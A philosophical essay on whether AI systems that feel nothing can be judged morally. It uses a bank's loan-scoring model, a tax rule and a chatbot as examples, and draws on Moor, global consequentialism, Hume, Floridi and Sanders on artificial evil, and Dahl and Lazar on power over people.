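# Moral evaluation of systems that feel nothing: power over human lives and the consequences of AI

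## What it means for a thing to be open to moral evaluation

To evaluate something morally is to judge it good or bad, right or wrong, just or unjust. Such judgements are usually about people and their actions, but people also call laws cruel, prisons inhumane and famines terrible, without supposing that a law or a famine has feelings. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now help determine who gets credit, who gets bail and what many people read, so it is reasonable to ask which of these moral terms apply to them. Philosophers have often approached this question by asking whether such systems are conscious. Another approach is to start with the people whose lives the systems affect.

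Müller (2021), in *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, divides the field along roughly this line. Some debates treat AI systems as objects, tools that humans make and use, and concern privacy, manipulation, opacity or bias. Others treat the systems as subjects and concern what ethics would demand of the machines themselves. Müller says the debates about tools don't depend on whether AI has intelligence or any other mental property, and would be the same if AI were simply the current stage of automation.

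### Four questions in one

The question "Does it matter morally?" combines at least four questions, and people who give different answers are sometimes answering different ones.

Someone who asks it may want to know whether anyone can wrong the thing. A being that matters for its own sake, and that others can therefore wrong, is a moral patient. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Grounds of Moral Status* defines the idea through reasons: a being has moral status if there are moral reasons, for that being's own sake, to treat it in some ways and not in others. A lot hangs on "for its own sake". Kant, on one reading, thought that people should avoid cruelty to animals because cruel habits spread to the treatment of humans. That is a reason to spare the dog, but it is a reason on behalf of the humans. The encyclopedia also warns against inferring a thing's status from how bad an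 act is. Wrecking a hospital's generator could kill people on the wards, and the generator would still not be one of the victims. (Utilitarians, who hold that the best act is the one with the best total consequences, can do without the notion of wronging someone. They ask whether the being's welfare counts in the total.)

Philosophers disagree about what makes something a moral patient. The leading candidate is sentience, the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026), in *Artificial Persons*, distinguish it from consciousness, which is having any experience at all. A creature that saw colours but found nothing pleasant or unpleasant would be conscious without being sentient. Most writers prefer sentience as the test because it is easier to see how pain and pleasure give rise to moral claims than how neutral experience could.

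A different question is whether the thing can do wrong. A moral agent is a being whose conduct can be right or wrong, not just useful or harmful. A newborn is a moral patient, because people can wrong it, but it is not a moral agent.

Whether someone is responsible for an act is a separate question from whether the act was wrong. People are responsible for what they did if they are fit targets of praise, blame or punishment for it. A nurse who injects the wrong drug because the pharmacy mislabeled the bottle did the wrong thing, but nobody should punish her for it.

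One may also ask whether the thing is good or bad for others, which requires only that it have effects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Concept of Evil* (2013) distinguishes a broad sense of "evil", which covers any bad state of affairs, including hurricanes and toothaches, from a narrow sense, which expresses the most severe condemnation and applies only to moral agents and what they do. In this report, the "moral field" means everything that people can properly judge in moral terms, whether or not anyone can wrong it or blame it. Moral agents and moral patients clearly belong to it, but people disagree about how much else does.

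### Four cases

Four cases pull the questions apart.

A hurricane comes ashore and destroys several thousand homes.

A tax rule takes away a family's childcare support once a parent's earnings pass a fixed threshold, so a small pay rise leaves some families poorer.

A loan-scoring model is a program that uses an applicant's financial record to estimate the chance of repayment, and the bank refuses anyone who scores below a cut-off. Müller points out that people affected by automated decisions often cannot find out how the system reached its result. If the program learnt its patterns from data, the experts may not know either.

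The last case is a chatbot that very many people consult about their health, money, politics and quarrels at home. Its influence on any one of them may be slight, but Lazar (2024), in *Automatic Authorities*, uses the example of an evenly divided electorate to explain why such influence can still matter. To illustrate with invented numbers, if ten million people vote and the chatbot changes one vote in two hundred, it changes 50,000 votes.

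| Case | Can anyone wrong it? | Can it do wrong? | Can it deserve blame? | Can it be good or bad for people? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hurricane | No | No | No | Yes |
| Tax rule | No | No, though legislators can | No, though legislators may | Yes |
| Loan-scoring model | Doubtful | Doubtful | Doubtful, though the bank or the builders may | Yes |
| Chatbot | Open | Disputed | Disputed | Yes |

The hurricane and the tax rule get the same answers when considered on their own, but people drafted the tax rule and voted for it, and they or their successors could repeal it. So when the rule is judged bad, the families have someone to complain to, which they don't when the storm is judged bad. People are responsible for the loan-scoring model too, although it may be harder to say which of them should answer for a particular refusal. Philosophers differ most about the chatbot, in every column except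 the one about its effects. The remaining uncertainty in that column is whether the chatbot is good or bad for people, and for which people.

### Moor's four grades

James Moor, a philosopher at Dartmouth College, published a scale of ethical agents in 2006 that bears on these questions. His *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (2009) explains it plainly. The scale is still in use, and Czyszczoń (2025) reassesses its value for regulators in light of the European Union's AI Act.

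Ethical impact agents are the lowest category. Their actions have ethical consequences, whether or not anyone intended them. A digital watch qualifies if it gets its owner to appointments on time. So do the robot camel jockeys of Qatar, which reduce the need to exploit children as riders. Moor also imagines a program with the millennium bug, which he calls "the Goodman agent". It compares dates by the last two digits of the year, so it places dates after 2000 before those of the late twentieth century. Moor classes it as an ethical impact agent before 2000 and an unethical one thereafter. The classification changes because the program's effects change with the date, even though its code stays the same.

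Implicit ethical agents have ethical considerations built into their design, typically for safety or security. Moor mentions the cockpit alarm that warns pilots when they are too close to the ground, and the cash machine that pays out the right sum and limits daily withdrawals. Designers can also build in vice. A computer that a virus has made to send spam is an implicit unethical agent. Explicit ethical agents can identify the ethical features of many different situations and work out what to do when principles conflict. In Moor's phrase, they act from ethics and not merely according to it. Full ethical agents do all of this and also have consciousness, free will and intentionality, the capacity to have thoughts about things. His model is the ordinary adult human.

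Moor allows in *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics* (2007) that one machine can fall under several of these grades, and that the line between implicit and explicit agents may sometimes be a matter of degree. The loan-scoring model is an ethical impact agent, and it is also an implicit one if its builders put in a safeguard against, for example, scoring people by race. The chatbot is harder to classify. In 2009 Moor thought that explicit ethical agents still belonged to science fiction, whereas Howells-Whitaker and Lazar now say that AI systems at their best can reflect capably on moral questions. In *Moral zombies* (2021), Véliz holds that nothing can identify ethical problems and respond to them adequately without sentience, and she therefore merges Moor's explicit and full agents into one category.

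Wandmacher (2016), in *The Bright Line of Ethical Agency*, argues that Moor's weaker ethical agents are not agents at all. That may well be true of a watch, but the lowest grade would lose little besides the name "agent", since it requires only consequences for people, which the watch still has. Robohub's *how ethical is your ethical robot* summarizes Moor's scale and describes the lowest grade as any machine that one can evaluate for its ethical consequences, which is very nearly the conclusion of the argument that follows.

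### The argument and its three conclusions

The argument is short:

1. Human lives matter. It is better that they go well than that they go badly.
2. Whatever substantially shapes human lives is open to judgement as good or bad by how it shapes them.
3. Some AI systems substantially shape human lives.
4. So those AI systems are open to judgement as good or bad by how they shape human lives.

The conclusion follows from (2) and (3) alone. Premise (1) gives a reason to believe (2) and explains why the judgement is a moral one. A hurricane also shapes coastlines, but nobody thinks it morally better or worse for a sandbank to lie further east.

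Plenty of evidence supports (3). Lazar lists automated systems that allocate health care, housing and visas, inform decisions about detention before trial, and rank search results. A lender can have a borrower's car disable itself after a missed payment. Although "substantially" is vague, it covers a refusal of bail and presumably excludes the punctual watch.

A critic would do better to object to (2), and could argue, for example, that a hurricane is merely unfortunate and that moral words apply only to agents and what they do. Whether or not that objection succeeds, it is not about what goes on inside the system. None of the premises concerns whether the system has experiences.

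If the argument works, it establishes only the evaluation claim, which is that people can judge a system that affects lives as good or bad by its effects. It does not settle which AI systems are good and which are bad, or imply that any of them is accountable for anything it has done.

The justification claim goes further, holding that someone must justify a system's power over people to those people. Shaping lives is not enough to establish this, because a hurricane shapes lives and nobody owes its victims a justification. The argument needs two more premises. The first is that the shaping amounts to power over people (roughly, the ability to substantially affect their interests, options, beliefs or desires), whether the system holds that power or others exercise it through the system. The second is that such power calls for justification to those under it. Lazar defends the second premise.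 He argues that when some exercise power over others, there is a presumptive objection from individual freedom, social equality and collective self-determination, and that good results may outweigh this objection without fully answering it. The power must also follow proper procedures and be held by those with the authority to use it. Even if a bank's model makes excellent lending decisions, a refused applicant could object that nobody will tell her the grounds or let her contest them. This claim does not depend on sentience either, since Lazar takes the conditions for exercising power to be quite different from those for being sentient or being a moral agent.

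According to the wrongdoing claim, the system itself can act wrongly. The argument for this claim needs the premise that the system is a moral agent, and experience may matter here. Véliz thinks that moral agency requires sentience. She opposes Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders, who defend what they call "mind-less morality".

One can stop at any of these points. For example, a person might think that a particular chatbot is bad for its users and that its makers owe those users an explanation of how they steer its answers, but still find it absurd to say that the chatbot sinned.

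### What "it is not conscious" settles

People sometimes respond to moral claims about AI by saying that the system is only a program and is not conscious. If that is true, it is a good answer to the question of whether anyone can wrong the system, provided we also accept what McClelland (2026), in *How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness*, calls sentientism, the view that something is a moral patient if and only if it is sentient. A thing that is not conscious is not sentient, so on this view it has no welfare to protect and nobody can wrong it.

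*AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) mentions rivals to sentientism on which an AI system that lacked consciousness might still be a moral patient because of its agency, its desires or its potential to perfect its own capacities. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar argue from the political philosophy of John Rawls, for whom a person is anyone with the capacity for a sense of justice and for a conception of the good. They contend that neither capacity requires sentience, so a system that felt nothing could in principle be a person, although they do not believe that any current system is one. The factual half of the reply is also not secure for future systems. In a 2020 survey that *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* cites, about 50% of philosophers of mind accepted or leaned towards accepting consciousness in future AI systems, and about 22% rejected it or leaned towards rejecting it.

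Even if both halves of the reply are true, they don't settle whether the system is good or bad for people, because that depends on how the lives of the applicants and the voters go. If a researcher proved that the loan-scoring model had some dim feeling as it worked, the refused applicants would be just as short of money, and the refusals just as fair or unfair. A sentient model's own welfare would count for something, and that might change a verdict on the world as a whole with the model in it, but it would not change the verdict on what the model does to applicants.

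Véliz reaches the same point by a thought experiment, and her agreement carries some weight because she denies that algorithms can be moral agents. She imagines moral zombies, creatures who act just as humans do but feel nothing. They could give to charity and protect vulnerable people, but also betray, threaten and assault. Since such creatures seem conceivable, she concludes that something can have a moral impact without being sentient, and she adds that hurricanes were already evidence of this. She rejects the further step from having a moral impact to being a moral agent, because she thinks a moral agent must be able to feel.

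## Judging things by their effects when nobody did wrong

A critic who applies moral terms only to agents and their acts will reject the premise that anything that substantially shapes human lives can be judged by how it shapes them. The premise matters most when a system does harm and nobody has done anything wrong, because there is no misconduct to judge.

Suppose a bank replaces its loan officers with a scoring model. The bank tests the model carefully on past applicants, follows the law and expects fewer defaults. But in one town, the main employer paid wages in cash until recently, so people there have thin financial records and the model refuses most of them. Some lose work because they can't borrow to replace a van. The old loan officers met applicants in person and would have lent to most of them. Nobody who built, tested or bought the model could reasonably have foreseen any of this.

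### Good or bad for what it leads to

A thing has instrumental value if it is good because of what it leads to. A vaccine is instrumentally good because it prevents illness, and a blocked drain is instrumentally bad because it floods the kitchen. Neither needs a mind to be good or bad in this way. The explanation has to end in things that are good or bad for their own sake. For Jeremy Bentham, these were pleasure and pain. *How to be a consequentialist about everything* (Ord, 2008) reports that he thought even people's motives were good or bad only because of their effects. But you can use the idea without agreeing with Bentham about pleasure. Anyone who thinks it is bad for people to lose their livelihoods can call a thing bad because it takes away their livelihoods.

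"Good" can also mean good of its kind, and the two senses are easy to confuse. Sepielli's *Consequentialism and the Evaluation of Action qua Action* illustrates the difference with football. Coaches can argue about whether a play is best because it scores points or because it runs down the clock, but someone who called it the best football play because it would contribute to world peace would misunderstand the phrase. When people say that it is good or bad that something exists or happens, they apply a standard with no such limits. By that standard, it would be bad if a gamma-ray burst hit the Earth and good if Sepielli's cold went away. The bank's model may be an excellent loan-scoring model, if that means one that predicts repayment well, and it may still be bad that the bank uses it on this town.

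Sepielli also argues that this broad standard has more authority than the standard of right action, so that anyone who does what is right rather than what is good is making a fetish of action. This view is controversial, but the evaluation claim doesn't depend on it. In one of his examples, a drought is about to kill 100 people when a flood saves them all but kills 50 others. A consequentialist, who thinks that the rightness of acts depends on how good their results are, infers that it would be right to do something that killed 50 people and saved 100. A deontologist, who thinks that some acts are wrong even when they have the best results, rejects the inference, but she can still agree that the flood was, on balance, a good thing. So people who disagree about when killing is permissible can still agree about the flood.

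### Assessing everything by its consequences

Consequentialists have mostly written about acts, but some judge everything by its effects. Derek Parfit wrote in 1984 that consequentialism covers whatever could make outcomes better or worse, including desires, beliefs, the climate and the colour of our eyes. Shelly Kagan calls the kinds of things a theory assesses "evaluative focal points" and says they could include atoms, the weather, sewer systems and suns. In 2000 Philip Pettit and Michael Smith named the position global consequentialism. In their formulation, the right x in any category is the best x, meaning the one that maximizes value.

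Part of their case is that a thing can have effects that don't come through anyone's acts. McElwee (2020), in *The Ambitions of Consequentialism*, quotes their example of a person who has taken to heart the rule of keeping promises. Other people can plan around her reliability before she has promised them anything, so a theory that valued the rule only for the acts it produces would miss some of the good it does. The bank's model could also have such effects. Townspeople who hear what happened to their neighbours may not apply, and a tally of refusals would not include them.

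Ord noticed that these statements leave something out. If the best climate is the one that would make outcomes best, is it the best climate for Oxford, for England or for the whole world? His solution is to assess a thing only in a role. One thing is better than another in a given role if the outcome would be better with the first thing in that role than with the second. Greaves (2016), in *Global consequentialism and the morality and laws of war*, states the whole view in these terms:

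Whatever kind of thing we are judging, the right one for a given role is the one that would have better consequences in that role than any alternative of the same kind, or than having none at all.

The best law to campaign for may differ from the best law to enact, because campaigning has effects of its own. Likewise, the same bank model might be bad for the town if it decided every application, but harmless if a loan officer received its score and then met the applicant.

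Ord also found that the comparison produces absurd results unless the two things are alternatives. Suppose he didn't scratch his finger, and he asks whether scratching it would have been worse than the Holocaust. If the Holocaust happens, the outcome is actual history. If he scratches his finger, the outcome is actual history, including the Holocaust, plus a scratch, so the scratch comes out worse. He avoids this by comparing two things only if each would be absent if the other were present. Anyone who calls the bank's model bad therefore has to say what the town would have had instead, such as the loan officers, a different model or no lending at all.

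Greaves's clause about having no F at all prevents a related mistake, since the best F can still be worse than none. Ord imagines that killing Helen would do less damage than killing anyone else Maxwell could kill. Helen is then the best person for Maxwell to kill, but it doesn't follow that he ought to kill her, because killing nobody would be better. Similarly, a vendor might prove that its model was the best on the market without showing that a bank should use any model.

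We can judge a thing by its consequences without requiring it to calculate them. Greaves points out that a law telling everyone to do whatever had the best results would probably be disastrous, because of the limits on what courts and citizens know and are motivated to do. Similarly, a lending model that applied a few fixed rules might be better for borrowers than one that estimated the total good each loan would do.

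### A bad climate and a wrong climate

Pettit and Smith apply the word "right" to everything they assess. Parfit and Kagan are more cautious, calling climates, rules and motives better or worse but keeping "right" for acts. Ord thinks it is an open question which view is correct, and he illustrates the difficulty by asking who has the obligation. If Maria ought to donate some money, the obligation is hers, but it doesn't seem to be anyone's in particular if Oxford ought to have a temperate climate in the twenty-third century.

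Chappell (2012), in *Fittingness*, argues that the question is not open. He denies that acts and eye colours are on a par, for two reasons that don't presuppose his own theory. The first is that acts have a natural set of alternatives, roughly the things the person acting would succeed in doing if she intended to. Eye colours have no such set, since one speaker may mean the colours possible for a child of these parents and another may mean all human eye colours. The second is that acts, unlike eye colours, respond to judgement. A person who decides that she ought to apologize may well do so, but deciding that she ought to have blue eyes won't change her eyes. It makes sense to ask her to justify the apology, but not her eye colour.

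None of this counts against the evaluation claim, because Chappell accepts that anything can be good or bad. He rejects the step from "bad" to "wrong", which the evaluation claim doesn't take. He even defends the global view's point that each thing needs assessing in its own right. For example, it might be good for a country to have a visible disposition to set off a doomsday device if attacked, because the disposition deters attackers, although setting off the device would be monstrous. He leaves a harder question for the wrongdoing claim, because a chatbot, unlike a climate, often changes its answer when someone gives it a reason.

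McElwee further limits which moral terms effects can justify. He argues that many moral judgements are partly about what there is reason to feel, which effects don't settle. He compares feelings with beliefs. A detective might sleep better if he believed that Jones was the murderer, but that gives him no reason to believe it. Similarly, if a demon arranged for malice always to have good results, people would have a practical reason to cultivate malice, but it would not become a virtue, because it still would not be admirable. If he is right, a chatbot that comforts many lonely people is good for them but not kind just because of this, and the bank's model is not callous just because the people it refuses suffer.

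### Hume on the sapling and the useful object

David Hume distinguished usefulness from virtue in the eighteenth century, and two of his passages seem to count against any moral judgement of mindless things.

The earlier one is in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (book 3, part 1, section 1). Hume is arguing against philosophers who thought that wrongness is a relation between things, which reason can discover as it discovers relations in geometry. In his example, an oak drops a seed, and the sapling grows taller than its parent and kills it. The relation is the same as when a child murders a parent, yet nobody thinks the sapling has committed a crime. Hume considers the reply that a murderer chooses and a tree does not. He answers that the choice only gives the killing a different cause and leaves the relation the same. He concludes that wrongness lies in the feelings of those who consider the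 act. The passage is good evidence that a sapling can't be guilty of murder, but Hume was not asking whether the oak's death was bad. If the oak had sheltered a village, its loss would be bad for the villagers.

The other passage, a note to the fifth section of *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), usually called the second *Enquiry*, bears more directly on the evaluation claim. Hume has been arguing in that section that people approve of virtues largely because they are useful. In the note he denies that this makes useful inanimate objects virtuous, because they excite very different feelings from useful people. Our feelings toward a useful person include affection, esteem and approval, and he holds that only thinking, rational beings are the proper objects of those feelings. He dismisses talk of the virtues of herbs and minerals as a quirk of language.

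So Hume would probably have refused to call a judgement on the bank's model a moral one. The disagreement is partly about a word. A reader who wants to keep "moral" for characters and acts can restate the evaluation claim to say that things that feel nothing can be good or bad for people in ways that give other people moral reasons to do something about them. The new wording takes nothing away from the people of the town. Hume's note does rule out praising or blaming the model for its effects alone, and McElwee agrees with him on this.

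### Whether judging people's acts would be enough

Other critics accept all of this but think it redundant, since we could just say that the bank ought to change the model instead of calling the model bad. In *Is Global Consequentialism More Expressive Than Act Consequentialism?*, Thornley argues that a theory that evaluates only acts can express nearly everything the global view was meant to add.

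Thornley's main case is Sarah, a doctor who kills a healthy person and uses the organs to save five patients. In a version where nobody will find out and the victim has no family or friends, consequentialists have to call her act right, but most people feel that something is badly wrong with Sarah. Global consequentialists, who also assess motives, can say that her act was right but her ruthless motives were wrong. Thornley replies that consequentialists who assess only acts can explain the unease too. The killing is evidence that Sarah is ruthless, and ruthless people tend to act wrongly in ordinary situations, so she has probably done wrong before and will probably do so again. These consequentialists can also tell people to develop compassionate motives, where global consequentialists would tell people to have them.

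In Thornley's last variation, the most useful one here, Sarah exists for only a moment. Her single act is right, and her ruthless motives make her less happy than compassionate ones would, but she didn't choose them and has no time to change them. Thornley says that her motives are unfortunate and that nothing about her is wrong. The bank is in much the same position during the months before anyone learns about the cash wages. Its decision was reasonable on the evidence it had, so under a theory that assesses only acts, it did nothing wrong. But the townspeople are still losing work, and to call that "unfortunate", as Thornley calls Sarah's motives, is already to judge how good or bad things are. Once the bank finds out, keeping the model becomes an act that people can call right or wrong, and they will base that judgement on a prior judgement of what the model does to the town.

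In *Global consequentialism*, Greaves (2020) defends the full global theory against several standard objections, but concludes that it may be no better than simply stressing that everything can be assessed as better or worse. The evaluation claim needs only this more modest position.

It also has support from political philosophy. In a note in *Direct Consequentialism, Unlimited*, Pettit (2024) remarks that it is hard to avoid being consequentialist about institutions, as opposed to individual choices, and cites an earlier paper of his for the argument. The tax rule on childcare support shows why this is plausible. The rule has no motives or character to criticize, but a critic can object to what it does to families and compare it with other rules the legislature might have passed. She can also object to how the legislature passed it, or call it unjust, though Rawls and Hayek disagreed about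 what that word can apply to. So Pettit's remark is more convincing if it means that effects must count in judging institutions than if it means that only effects count.

### Natural, moral and artificial evil

Philosophers of religion have long used the term "natural evil" for harm without a wrongdoer, such as the harm caused by earthquakes, floods and disease. Moral evil, such as torture and war, is evil that people bring about and are responsible for. "Evil" is meant broadly here and includes even toothaches. The distinction arose mainly from the problem of why a good and all-powerful God would permit either kind.

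Floridi and Sanders proposed a third kind of evil in *Artificial Evil and the Foundation of Computer Ethics* (2001). In one of their examples, a computerized monitor restarts during an operation because its software isn't fully compatible with other programs in use, which puts the patient at greater risk. In another, someone dies because traffic delayed the ambulance. They think that people who call these cases bad luck or technical incidents are only admitting ignorance. They sort the sources of evil by whether they are natural or artificial, and by whether they regulate themselves in pursuit of their own goals.

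| | Natural | Artificial |
|---|---|---|
| Self-regulating | People, animals | Robots, expert systems, software viruses |
| Not self-regulating | Floods, earthquakes | Traffic, inflation, pollution |

Moral evil comes from responsible agents in the top left cell, and artificial evil comes from anything in the right-hand column. The rest is natural evil, which includes harm done by people who aren't responsible for it, such as a healthy carrier who unknowingly spreads a disease.

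Floridi and Sanders give a patient-centred definition of an evil action, where the patient is whoever or whatever the action affects. An action is evil if it damages, or can damage, the patient's welfare severely and unnecessarily. The definition does not mention what the agent intended, understood or felt. It is narrower than the evaluation claim in leaving out mild harms, which can still be bad for people. It also covers far more kinds of patient, because Floridi and Sanders choose the word "damage" over "harm" to include things without a nervous system. They argue that artificial agents can suffer evil as well as cause it. The evaluation claim does not require this, because its patients are people.

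An obvious objection is that artificial evil is just moral evil, since people made the machines. Floridi and Sanders concede this for harms such as pollution, which follow directly from what people do. But they compare the makers of self-regulating systems to parents, who may share some of the blame for what a child does but do not normally take all of it. They add that someone who hands over a coin is hardly responsible for the decisions others make by tossing it. The coin comparison is weaker than they suppose. A bank that decided loan applications by tossing a coin would still be responsible for the results, because it chose to use a coin. Whether artificial evil is a separate kind of evil therefore depends on who is responsible for such systems, and on whether a program can itself be a moral agent, as Floridi and Sanders argued in 2004. But the person on the operating table is in danger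 however those questions are answered, and Floridi and Sanders's definition lets us say so without answering them first.

Floridi and Sanders also observe that the boundary between natural and moral evil shifts over time. People once had little choice but to endure famine and flood. A death from smallpox today would be a moral evil, they say, because people can now prevent it, and the same goes for most of the ten plagues of Egypt. After a disaster, people now ask first whether someone could have stopped it.

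### If hurricanes qualify, what has anyone learned about AI?

A sceptic may accept that AI systems can be evaluated but find this unremarkable, since storms, sewers and suns can be evaluated too.

The claim that things can be judged by their effects applies to storms as well as chatbots, and is meant to. Judgements become informative when they compare a specific system in a specific role with specific alternatives. In the same way, every object has a weight, but engineers still need to know how much a particular lorry weighs before it crosses a particular bridge. The general claim justifies making such judgements, and is useful mainly for ruling out bad arguments.

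We can judge a system by its effects even when nobody did wrong. The bank could truthfully tell the town that it had followed every procedure, and people would still be losing work because of the loan refusals. Townspeople who conclude from this harm that someone at the bank must be guilty are mistaken, though they are right to want the model changed. Similarly, a chatbot built to comfort lonely people is bad for them if it leaves them lonelier, even if its makers meant well and it writes warmly. A model can also predict repayment very well and still do more harm than the arrangement it replaced.

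A defender of the bank's model could still accept the evaluation claim and argue that cheaper lending elsewhere outweighs the losses in one town.

The same kind of judgement applies to the model and the hurricane, but they also differ in how much control people have over them. McElwee suggests that talk of the "right climate" makes sense if it means the climate it would be right to choose if someone could. Nobody can choose hurricanes, so judging one to be bad mainly helps people decide how to shelter from the next. A bank can usually alter its model, give it a smaller role or switch it off, and judging the model to be bad gives the bank a reason to do so. If people could no longer direct, correct or stop the system, it would still be bad for them, but they would have to deal with it more as they deal with the weather.

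## What power over people is, and whether it takes a mind to have it

People who complain that a bank or a search company has too much power mean that it has power over them. This is different from the everyday sense in which a hurricane is more powerful than a bank's lending model. A hurricane can flatten a town in an afternoon, and nobody can alter it or switch it off, as a bank usually can with its model. A program might also have power over people, depending on what having such power requires.

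### Power to and power over

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Power* (2005) explains that theorists disagree deeply about what "power" means. Some take it to be an ability to do things, or "power to". Thomas Hobbes, for example, thought that a person's power was her present means of getting some future good. A chatbot that explains eviction law to a tenant who can't afford a lawyer increases her power to stay in her home. Lazar thinks language models may similarly empower many people who can't pay for professional advice, but that AI in general mostly empowers those who are already advantaged. He treats "power to" mainly as a matter of sharing benefits fairly, and concentrates on "power over" people.

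In *The Concept of Power* (1957), the political scientist Robert Dahl gave a definition that later writers still start from: A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something B would not otherwise do. Dahl imagines standing on a street corner and "commanding" all the drivers to keep to the right. They all do, but he has no power over them, because they would have kept right anyway. A policeman who sends traffic left when most of it would have gone straight ahead does have power over the drivers.

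Dahl turned this into a measurement. Let p₁ be the probability that B does something if A acts, and p₂ the probability that B does it if A doesn't act. The amount of A's power over B in this matter is then

M = p₁ − p₂

Dahl measures one person's power over another by M, the change the first person makes in the probability that the second will do something. In his example, a student called Jones has about one chance in a hundred of reading a certain book over the holidays. A polite request from Dahl makes no difference, so M is zero. If Dahl threatens to fail Jones and the chance rises to 99 in 100, M is 0.98. M can also be negative. Suppose a boy would have stayed at home, but always goes swimming when his father asks him to stay and mow the lawn. The father then has a perverse sort of power over him. Dahl points out that M does not depend on what the first person intends.

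Max Weber's older definition seems to require a mind. He defined power as the probability that someone in a social relationship can carry out his own will despite resistance, so a thing without a will could not have it. Dahl also confined power to relations among people, but mainly for convenience. He acknowledged that ordinary speech applies the word to relations with objects as well, but thought that relations among human beings gave him enough to study. His "actors" included offices and nation-states. If a loan-scoring program took the professor's place in Dahl's formula, the subtraction would work the same way.

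Lazar's notion of power is broader than Dahl's, because it isn't limited to effects on what people do. If Alice breaks Bob's arm, she exercises power over him even if his behavior doesn't change. As Bales (2024) emphasizes in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, such power is an ability, and a person can have it without using it. He also borrows an example to show that power over people need not be bad for them. A basketball coach decides how the players train and who plays where, but does so with their consent and for their benefit, and it would be odd to say that the coach disempowers them. The example doesn't settle when such power needs a justification or what would count as one.

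### Three routes and three measures

Lazar describes three ways of exercising power over someone. One is to affect the person's interests directly, as Alice does with Bob's arm and as the bank does when it refuses a loan. Another is to change the person's options. If Alice threatens to break Bob's arm unless he hands over his employer's secrets, he can no longer safely stay silent. Software often removes an option altogether. Meta put a four-foot boundary around each user's avatar in its virtual world Horizon so that others could not invade its space, and many image generators will not draw celebrities. Software can also add options, for instance by showing someone a job advertisement she would not have found herself.

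The remaining way to exercise power over people is to change their beliefs and desires. Alice might show Bob evidence that the public would benefit from the secrets, which counts as an exercise of power even though she tells him nothing false. Search engines and chatbots mostly affect people in this way, by selecting and summarizing what people read. Lazar argues that a company cannot make this selection neutrally, because people disagree about which information matters. So even a company that intends only to help exercises power over its users.

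Lazar judges how much power someone has by its degree, scope and concentration. Degree is how large and robust the effects on a person are. It is high if A can decide whether B goes to prison and low if A can only decide which advertisements B sees. Scope is how much of a person's life the power affects. The loan-scoring model has a high degree of power in a narrow area, while a chatbot that someone consults about health, work and marriage may have a low degree of power over nearly all of that person's life.

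Concentration is how many people one party has power over. Lazar mentions Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, a program that American courts have used to predict whether defendants will reoffend. Before such programs, people could influence bail decisions in many jurisdictions at once only through legislatures and courts. Now the head of one company can do so by choosing one definition of fairness over another.

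A party can also have very little power over each person and a lot over all of them together, as in Lazar's example of the evenly divided electorate. The influence has to favor one side, though, because a chatbot that moved as many voters to the left as to the right could change many votes without changing the result.

### When the power belongs to the system

When a bank uses a model to reject an applicant, the bank seems to have power over her, with the model as its tool. Lazar agrees if the system only applies rules that people wrote for it, or if its designers or users effectively control it. But he thinks a system may itself exercise power if it learned its behaviour from data and works too fast and on too large a scale for anyone to control.

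He suggests, roughly, that A very likely has power over B if A can substantially affect B, could do otherwise, and is not under the effective control of another agent. Effective control means that people can actually direct, correct or stop what the system does.

| Case | Substantially affects people? | Could do otherwise? | Free of others' effective control? | Who has the power? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
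| Hurricane | Yes | No | Yes | Nobody |
| Tax rule | Yes | No | No | The legislature |
| Loan-scoring model | Yes | Doubtful | No | The bank |
| Chatbot | Yes, at least in aggregate | Arguably | In part | Its makers, and perhaps the chatbot |

The hurricane meets every condition for having power over people except the ability to do otherwise. The tax rule also fails that condition, since a rule can't depart from its own wording, and legislators can repeal the rule.

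The bank has effective control over the loan-scoring model in general, because it can replace the model or move the cut-off whenever it likes. But in the months before anyone learns about the cash wages, the bank doesn't know there is anything to correct, so it has no reason to try to stop the model from harming the town. The power is still the bank's during those months, even though the bank doesn't know what it is doing with that power.

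Lazar calls chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude "pretty clear cases" of systems that exercise power over their users, but some of that power belongs to the companies that make them. He also observes that when makers train a model to refuse certain requests, they are in effect using it to govern its users. For example, the company has the power to make every copy of a chatbot refuse to draw celebrities, because it chose the policy and can reverse it. But no employee chose the advice the chatbot gives one user about a quarrel at home, and none will read it. The company can change such advice only by retraining the model or adding instructions, which also affects everyone else's conversations. So it is more accurate to say that the company has power over the general pattern of answers, and that the chatbot, if it meets the other conditions, has some power over individual answers within that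 pattern.

Lazar's conditions are meant to be enough for power, so a system that fails one of them might still have some. Dahl's policeman has power over the drivers even though he takes orders from a chief who can dismiss him. Perhaps a chatbot under its maker's control could have power in the same way. That would make the maker more powerful, just as having more officers lets a chief direct more traffic.

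### Whether software could do otherwise

Lazar's conditions support his view that a system can have power without being sentient or a moral agent. The conditions about affecting people and being controlled concern the people affected and the abilities of whoever might control the system. Only the ability to do otherwise concerns the system itself, so if power requires a mind, it must be because of this condition. Lazar does not explain what it would mean for software to have this ability.

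On a strict reading, a thing could have done otherwise only if it might have acted differently in exactly the same circumstances. Most software fails this test, because the same code, input and random numbers produce the same output. But if the laws of nature are deterministic, the professor fails it too, and it would be strange if a discovery in physics could show that he never had any power over Jones. A chatbot that picks its words partly by a truly random process would pass, but so would a roulette wheel driven by such a process, even though the wheel makes no decisions about anybody.

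A looser reading requires only that the thing would have acted differently in different circumstances. The loan-scoring model meets this requirement, because it would have given a higher score to an applicant with a longer record. But the hurricane meets it too, since it would have turned out to sea if the winds had been different.

Dung's *Understanding Artificial Agency* describes something in between, though not in response to Lazar. Dung wants an account of agency that does not presuppose an understanding of consciousness, and he rates systems on several dimensions, including goal-directedness. In the minimal sense, a system has a goal if attributing the goal to it helps to predict, understand or control its behaviour. A chess program has goals in this sense and a pocket calculator doesn't. In a more demanding sense, a goal-directed system represents the possible outcomes of each available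 action and their value, then picks the action with the highest expected value. Dung contrasts this with habit, in which a system has learned that certain actions tend to work in certain situations but does not represent their outcomes.

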